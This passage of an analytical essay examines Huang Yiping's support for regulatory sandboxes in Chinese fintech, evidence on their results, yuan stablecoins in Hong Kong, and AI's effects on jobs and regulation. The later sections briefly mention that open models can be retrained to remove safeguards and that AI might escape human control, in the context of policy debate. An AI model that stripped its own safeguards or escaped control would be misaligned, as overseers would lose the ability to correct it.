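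China Banking News lists four projects in the pilot: a system from the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China that used connected devices to trace products and support supply-chain finance, a blockchain service from the Bank of China, a project from CITIC aiBank and a credit-information service from Baihang Credit. Three of the four backers were banks. Projects like these may be useful, but they are very different from the risky start-up in the group's model.

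The pilot was still running in 2024. In its annual report for that year, the People's Bank of China counted more than 380 applications tested, probably the total since the pilot began. A Chinese study from the same year, *金融强国视域下中国版"监管沙盒"的构建与完善*, found that the projects had helped bring digital technology into financial services and were generally low-risk. It recommended better criteria for choosing projects, stronger protection for customers and closer supervision after the test.

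Low risk is good for customers, but it means the pilot provides little evidence of whether the group was right. In the model, ordinary supervision can usually handle low-risk projects from reliable companies. The case for a sandbox depends on risky projects, which would come mostly from the unlicensed companies that the pilot was set up to exclude.

Huang continued to support sandboxes after the pilot began, in his 2022 comments on financial marketing and in his lecture to the legislators. According to Peking University, he told Southern Weekly in June 2023 that it was critically important for financial institutions to work with regulators through "sandbox supervision". This is close to what the pilot already did, since he mentioned financial institutions and not unlicensed companies.

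### Sun Guofeng's objection

Sun Guofeng, then head of the central bank's finance research institute, argued in September 2017 that sandboxes were unsuitable for wide use in China. In his view, a sandbox helps where companies have too little incentive to innovate, and he thought Chinese companies already had plenty because the market was huge and profits came fairly easily. He saw too little regulation as the country's biggest fintech problem. He also expected that companies of every size would rush to join a sandbox and quickly overwhelm it.

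Others at the central bank disagreed. Li Wei, director of its technology department, said later that year that traditional institutions were too cautious about fintech while internet companies paid too little attention to the rules. Li blamed this partly on the lack of a good way to test new products. Liu reported both views in *Central Bank Official Calls for Space to Test Fintech*. Li wanted an "experimental field" between the laboratory and the market, but did not describe how it would work.

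The Peking University group's own survey of other countries offers some support for Sun's view. The group noted that enthusiastic adopters such as Britain and Singapore were financial centres with small home markets and too little innovation, while the United States, with a large market and strong technology companies, had moved late and cautiously. China looks more like the United States in this respect. The group still wanted a sandbox, partly because so many competitors had one and China needed to keep its lead in fintech.

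Its better answer to Sun is that a sandbox can have a different purpose in China. If the problem is too many companies of unknown quality, a sandbox with strict entry requirements might give regulators a way to sort them. This doesn't settle whether regulators have the capacity to handle a rush of companies. The pilot avoided a rush by excluding most of the companies Sun expected to join, so his prediction remains untested.

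Experience abroad suggests Huang was right to worry about the workload. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a review of the first decade, the American law professor Hilary Allen cites a 2019 survey in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources their sandboxes would need. Each company wants individual advice and safeguards written for its own product. China would face far more applicants if it let unlicensed companies apply.

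Han and Xu were less hostile to a sandbox than Sun was. They thought it could show that Chinese regulators were committed to innovation, but that China needed much deeper reforms to move towards regulation by broad principles.

### Results from Britain and elsewhere

Most of the quantitative evidence on sandboxes comes from Britain and concerns the companies that took part. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) used companies' different joining dates to compare those already in the sandbox with others. After joining, companies raised about 15 per cent more capital and were 50 per cent more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

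According to the working-paper version, the gains were larger for small and young companies, and new and foreign investors became more common. Companies gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law. This suggests that much of the benefit came from reassuring investors and helping inexperienced managers understand the rules.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, were less convinced that joining helped. They matched each sandbox company with a similar young company outside it and compared both groups before and after entry. Sandbox companies raised capital in 17.4 per cent of quarters, against 12.8 per cent for the others. But their rate was 19.6 per cent before they joined and 16.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the two groups seems to reflect the sandbox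 attracting or selecting better companies rather than any benefit from joining.

The two studies use different statistical methods, which may explain part of the disagreement. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 sandbox companies in their main fundraising comparison, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Their finding on selection is encouraging for the Peking University group, whose design depends on choosing good companies at entry. But the British regulator was choosing companies in a well-regulated market, and a Chinese regulator might have to pick from a much worse pool.

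Hellmann and colleagues did find benefits for companies outside the sandbox. When a company joined, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two or three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. Rivals may learn from the test what the regulator will accept. If so, a sandbox could make a market more contestable, as Huang wants for digital platforms. But the same pattern could also appear if regulators tend to admit companies from industries that are about to grow.

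Neither study measured whether customers were better off or the financial system was safer. This is Allen's main criticism, and she also doubts that regulators learn as much as supporters hope. Companies that already comply with the law have no need to apply, and those that deny the law covers them do not bother, so regulators see an unusual sample of companies. Regulators may also come to care about the success of the companies they chose and lose some of their independence.

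Allen argues that regulators could offer advice through an ordinary innovation office without relaxing any rules. In Britain, chief executives who already knew financial law gained less from the sandbox, which supports this argument. But an unlicensed Chinese company would need more than advice, because it would still have no legal way to test its product on customers.

Allen cites research by the law professor Douglas Sarro on Canadian crypto-asset trading platforms, which found that regulators kept using special sandbox arrangements long after the companies had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled a familiar one from the securities business or after it had seriously harmed customers. Under the Peking University group's fifth step, regulators would keep watching companies after the test, but they would also need to recognise unfamiliar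 risks and be willing to withdraw a licence from a company they had approved.

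## Applying the approach to stablecoins and AI

Huang discussed two newer technologies, stablecoins and AI, in an interview with the South China Morning Post. Peking University, where he works, republished it on 8 December 2025 as *Economist Huang Yiping on why China’s AI push must be ‘job-oriented’*. He wanted China to take part in both technologies but to move carefully. He worried about the effects of stablecoins on capital flows, money laundering and financial stability, while his concerns about AI were mainly about workers.

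### Stablecoins, starting in Hong Kong

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep it worth a fixed amount of an ordinary currency, usually one US dollar. The issuer takes in a dollar, creates a token and holds the dollar in reserve, typically as a bank deposit or short-term government debt. People can send the token to each other over the internet without using a bank. If holders doubt the reserve, they may all ask for their money back at once, as in a bank run.

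Huang called China's 2017 ban on cryptocurrencies sensible because the country had to maintain its capital controls, fight money laundering and keep financial order. He had sounded less sure between his two terms on the Monetary Policy Committee, when he said China might need to change its cryptocurrency rules to avoid missing new technology, according to Forkast's *China should reconsider its ban on cryptocurrencies, says former central bank official*. He may have changed his mind, but he could also consistently support a ban on trading Bitcoin and want China to learn from the technology.

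Huang's main reason for taking part is that dollar stablecoins could weaken other currencies if they spread. He told the Post that a new international payment system could grow up around them, because stablecoins are mostly useful for payments between countries. He also recalled that Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, had advised taking part but moving slowly.

Under Huang's plan, once regulators are more confident of their risk controls, China could first introduce yuan stablecoins in Hong Kong while insulating the mainland and maintaining tight supervision. It could later open the mainland market gradually, but he put that "much further down the road". He expected individuals and small companies to use stablecoins for small payments, while the digital yuan, the central bank's digital currency, would handle larger trade payments and cross-border investment.

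Hong Kong would in effect be a citywide regulatory sandbox. It has its own currency and financial regulators, and Huang regards it as a separate market. He also knows its financial industry through his membership of the Hong Kong stock exchange's Mainland China Advisory Group.

But tokens move between digital wallets without border checks. A mainland resident who obtained yuan stablecoins could use them to send money abroad that a bank would have refused to transfer. Insulation would therefore depend on controlling the places where people exchange tokens for ordinary money and checking their identities. Strict insulation also limits what the trial can show, because foreign traders want yuan largely to pay suppliers on the mainland.

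Huang gave no thresholds for moving from one stage to the next, such as a record of prompt redemption or a ceiling on illegal transfers. Without them, officials could postpone the next stage indefinitely, or rush into it because dollar stablecoins were spreading.

### AI and productivity

Huang sees AI as a historic opportunity for China to narrow its gap with the United States. He told the Post that China still trails in original invention but is better at putting new technology to practical use. He said the countries that gained most from earlier industrial revolutions were not always those that made most of the inventions.

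The evidence for this is still thin. Economists measure the gain from new technology through total-factor productivity, which compares an economy's output with its labour, capital and other inputs. In preliminary research, Huang and his colleagues found no obvious sign that AI had raised productivity by this measure across the Chinese economy. They did find clear gains in some sectors, especially those that make AI tools and products. These gains offer only modest support for his strategy, which depends on ordinary industries using AI well.

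Huang compares AI today to computers in their early days. In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains did appear later. At a Shanghai conference in September 2026, Huang said that AI's effect might be hard to see for similar reasons: faulty measurement, delays, and the time companies need to reorganise. He was still unsure whether the enormous investment in AI would bring lasting gains or turn out to be a bubble.

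### Jobs as a test of innovation

In the December 2025 interview, Huang said some damage to employment might be inevitable. He asked whether replacing most workers with AI was worth pursuing at all, and cited other scholars' calls for China to prioritize jobs.

Six months later, Huang gave a fuller explanation to the Securities Times, saying that AI could set off a "substitution spiral". It is reasonable for a company to replace workers to cut costs, but as more companies do it, households earn less and buy less. Companies then defend their share of a shrinking market by replacing still more workers.

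A hypothetical example, not Huang's, shows why no company would stop the spiral alone. Suppose a company can save 6 million yuan a year by replacing workers who cost 10 million with AI that costs 4 million. If the workers then spend 8 million less, and 1 per cent of that spending used to go to the company, it loses only 80,000 yuan in sales. Other businesses lose the remaining 7.92 million. Total demand falls only if the company's owners and the AI supplier, who now have the 10 million, spend less than 8 million of it.

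Past industrial revolutions eventually created more jobs than they destroyed. Huang asked Jason Furman, the economist who chaired the British panel on digital competition, how confident he was that this would happen again. Furman replied that six months earlier he might have said it would, but he was no longer very confident. Later that June, Huang said he did not know either, though he was not pessimistic. He added that public policy would have to do more to keep supply and demand in balance.

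In a talk in July 2026, Huang pointed to the Engels pause, the decades of Britain's industrial revolution when output per person kept growing but real wages stagnated and most of the gains went to the owners of capital. In his account, labour's share of income recovered only after 1870, with the help of trade unions and social insurance. He expected AI to favour capital in the same way, and to make it harder for new graduates to find work because employers would prefer people with practical experience. This is in tension with an idea he had mentioned in June, that AI might give a worker with two years' experience the knowledge of a veteran.

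Huang doubted that interest rates and government spending could solve the problem, because they are meant to smooth short-term swings and weak demand could become permanent. He had told a conference in October 2025 that AI would not change the monetary policy framework as long as the policy's goal was stable prices, according to Reuters' *China monetary policy framework to remain same amid AI impact* (2025). In July he instead proposed better unemployment insurance, retraining, stricter oversight of platform monopolies and redistributing some of platforms' excess profits. In the long run, China could explore a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He had said in June that such an income was important but not enough, because people also need to feel needed.

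This adds a social test to Huang's earlier concern with consumer and financial risks. His 2022 lecture to the legislators had criticised the poor conditions of delivery workers, but that complaint was about how platforms treated people who had jobs. Under the new test, an AI system that answers a bank's customers accurately, safely and cheaply could still be a bad innovation if it put thousands of call-centre staff out of work.

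Huang wants "employment-first AI innovation" that helps workers instead of replacing them, but this test is hard to apply because the same software often does both. A clerk who can handle twice as many cases is more productive, and the employer may then need half as many clerks. In June, Huang admitted that he did not yet have very specific recommendations.

The government has since moved closer to his position. On 23 October 2026 the State Council told local governments to be prudent about how widely and quickly labour-intensive industries adopt AI. In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) considered it new for officials to call so clearly for slower adoption, but noted that policy still strongly favoured spreading the technology.

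### Carrying the fintech tools over to AI

Huang has applied his fintech tools to AI in finance. In *Financial Regulation in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Huang (2025) suggested algorithm audits and sandbox methods to deal with opaque algorithms, threats to privacy and the concentration of risk. He had also proposed sandboxes for other digital businesses in the 2022 lecture, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Extending the tools to general-purpose models, which can carry out tasks in almost any field, is an inference from how the tools work, not Huang's own position.

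A limited trial suits a bank's credit model. The bank can try the model on a few thousand borrowers, cap the size of each loan, and compare defaults and refusals with those under its old method. If the loans are short-term, the bank has results within months. If the model does badly, the bank goes back to the old method, and the cap on loan size limits its losses.

A company that runs a general-purpose model on its own servers can also limit the number of users and switch the model off. But a trial may still harm people who never agreed to take part, such as the victims of someone who uses the model to write convincing scam messages. The regulator would also have to decide what to measure, because one user may ask for medical advice and the next for computer code.

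Small trials are also likely to miss rare harms. If a harm strikes each user independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A trial that finds no cases among 10,000 users, the American sandbox cap, therefore rules out only rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. Among 100 million users, a rate just under that would mean almost 30,000 cases.

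Openly downloadable models are even harder to regulate. Once a developer publishes the files, anyone can copy them, run them privately and retrain them to remove safeguards. The developer cannot count the users or recall the copies. A regulator could require a trial before publication, but a trial of the original model would not show how altered versions behave.

Licensing requires a company that regulators can hold responsible and an activity they can define. A bank meets both conditions, and it remains answerable for its lending even if it buys the credit model from someone else. Huang prefers to regulate by activity, which would cover an AI service that lends money or sells insurance. It would not cover most uses of a general-purpose model, because people need no licence to do the same things themselves. Regulators could license developers instead, but Huang counts the cost of a licence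 among the barriers that protect established companies. Strict licensing might make AI safer but also make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

An inspector auditing a credit model can rerun old applications, change one detail such as the applicant's sex or home province, and see whether the decision changes. The inspector can also compare the model's decisions with borrowers' repayment records. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, so an auditor can only sample its behaviour, and an update may soon make the findings out of date. Publishing the model openly helps because independent researchers can examine it without the company's permission, though their findings may not hold for modified copies.

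Compensation works when the victim, the loss and the responsible company are all clear. If a bank overcharges a borrower because of a faulty model, the borrower can get the money back. Responsibility is less clear with a general-purpose model, because the developer, the business that built a service on it and the user may each blame the others. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes and keeps companies liable for harm to third parties during a test. But liability does not ensure that a company could pay for a catastrophe, and it does not help workers who lose their jobs to a product that works as intended.

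Even in banking, a model can pass all these checks and still add to systemic risk. *Artificial Intelligence in China's Banking Sector* (Lin, 2026), which draws partly on interviews with regulators and practitioners, warns that if many banks use similar algorithms, they may respond to a shock in the same way and make it worse. This resembles Huang's worry about lenders that all watch borrowers' cash flow. A sandbox that tests one bank's model at a time cannot detect this problem, so regulators would also need to know how many banks depend on the same model or supplier.

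### What China already requires

Chinese AI rules already include some of these tools. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, explicitly adopt the "inclusive and prudent" approach. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

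This looks like the filing stage of Huang's scheme for algorithms, but its purpose is broader. The measures protect privacy and forbid discrimination, and also require content to uphold "core socialist values". A model that meets these requirements could still fail Huang's test on jobs.

In finance, Lin found regulators moving towards a flexible, risk-based framework, and the financial regulator issued guidance on AI in banking and insurance in June 2026. Huang's ideas are easiest to apply in finance because the companies already have licences, capital and supervisors.

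Sandboxes for AI in general are less developed. Chinese researchers have proposed one for generative AI, and the fintech pilot already admits products that use AI. China Daily (2026) reports that the government began a pilot programme for AI ethics reviews in 2026, starting in provinces and cities with national AI pilot zones. The programme tests a review method region by region, so it is not a sandbox in Huang's sense.

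### Early limits or gradual rules

China has no single law covering all of AI, but it has committed to drafting AI legislation. Many Chinese scholars writing about it want to proceed step by step. Zhang (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, described the existing approach as a series of quick, specific responses to problems that had begun to cause public concern, starting with recommendation algorithms. In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University called for "moving fast in small steps" because the wider effects of a new technology may take about ten years to become visible.

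*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on AI legislation in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, makes the sharpest case against early, strict and comprehensive rules. It argues that supporters of such rules lump together risks that arise at different stages of the technology, in systems of different ability and in different settings. A law built around a list of these risks would therefore fit none of them well. The essay proposes matching the rules to what a system can do, how good its judgement is and what task people give it.

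The approach is persuasive for harms that start small and regulators can undo. If a recommendation algorithm treats some customers unfairly, regulators can order the company to change it and compensate the customers, and they can write a better rule. A mistaken early rule could keep out a useful product or a new competitor for years.

The case for binding limits before deployment is strongest where the first serious failure could be very large or permanent. Regulators cannot rely on trial and error when a model could help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, or when its operators could lose control of it. Companies also find it hard to hold back on their own, because each risks losing its market to a rival that continues. Protesters who marched between AI companies' London offices in February 2026 wanted development to pause until legal safeguards and democratic controls were in place.

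Supporters of early binding rules can point to P2P lending in China, where the decisive rules came too late. Supporters of gradual rules can fairly reply that a simple entry requirement would have prevented much of the damage without a comprehensive law. But an entry requirement is a binding limit before deployment, so the precedent supports at least some early rules.

The two approaches can be combined. At a government-backed forum in Beijing in March 2026, Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, called for agile governance and for AI that creates jobs. But Li also wanted an absolute ban on AI gaining the ability to escape human control, according to the China Development Research Foundation's record of the session. The hard part is turning that ban into a test that developers must pass before releasing a model, and deciding who runs the test.

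Huang's view on loss of control or catastrophic risk from AI is unknown. The December 2025 interview and the press reports of his July and September 2026 talks contain no statement from him on either. In June, the Securities Times reporter mentioned a possible existential crisis for humanity, but the discussion was about people losing their sense of purpose. Those conversations dealt mainly with the economy, so his silence is not evidence that he dismisses the danger or that he shares the fear. He supported banning cryptocurrencies first and allowing cautious trials later, but his reasons were capital controls, money laundering and financial order. It would be a guess to say he would want the same sequence for advanced AI.
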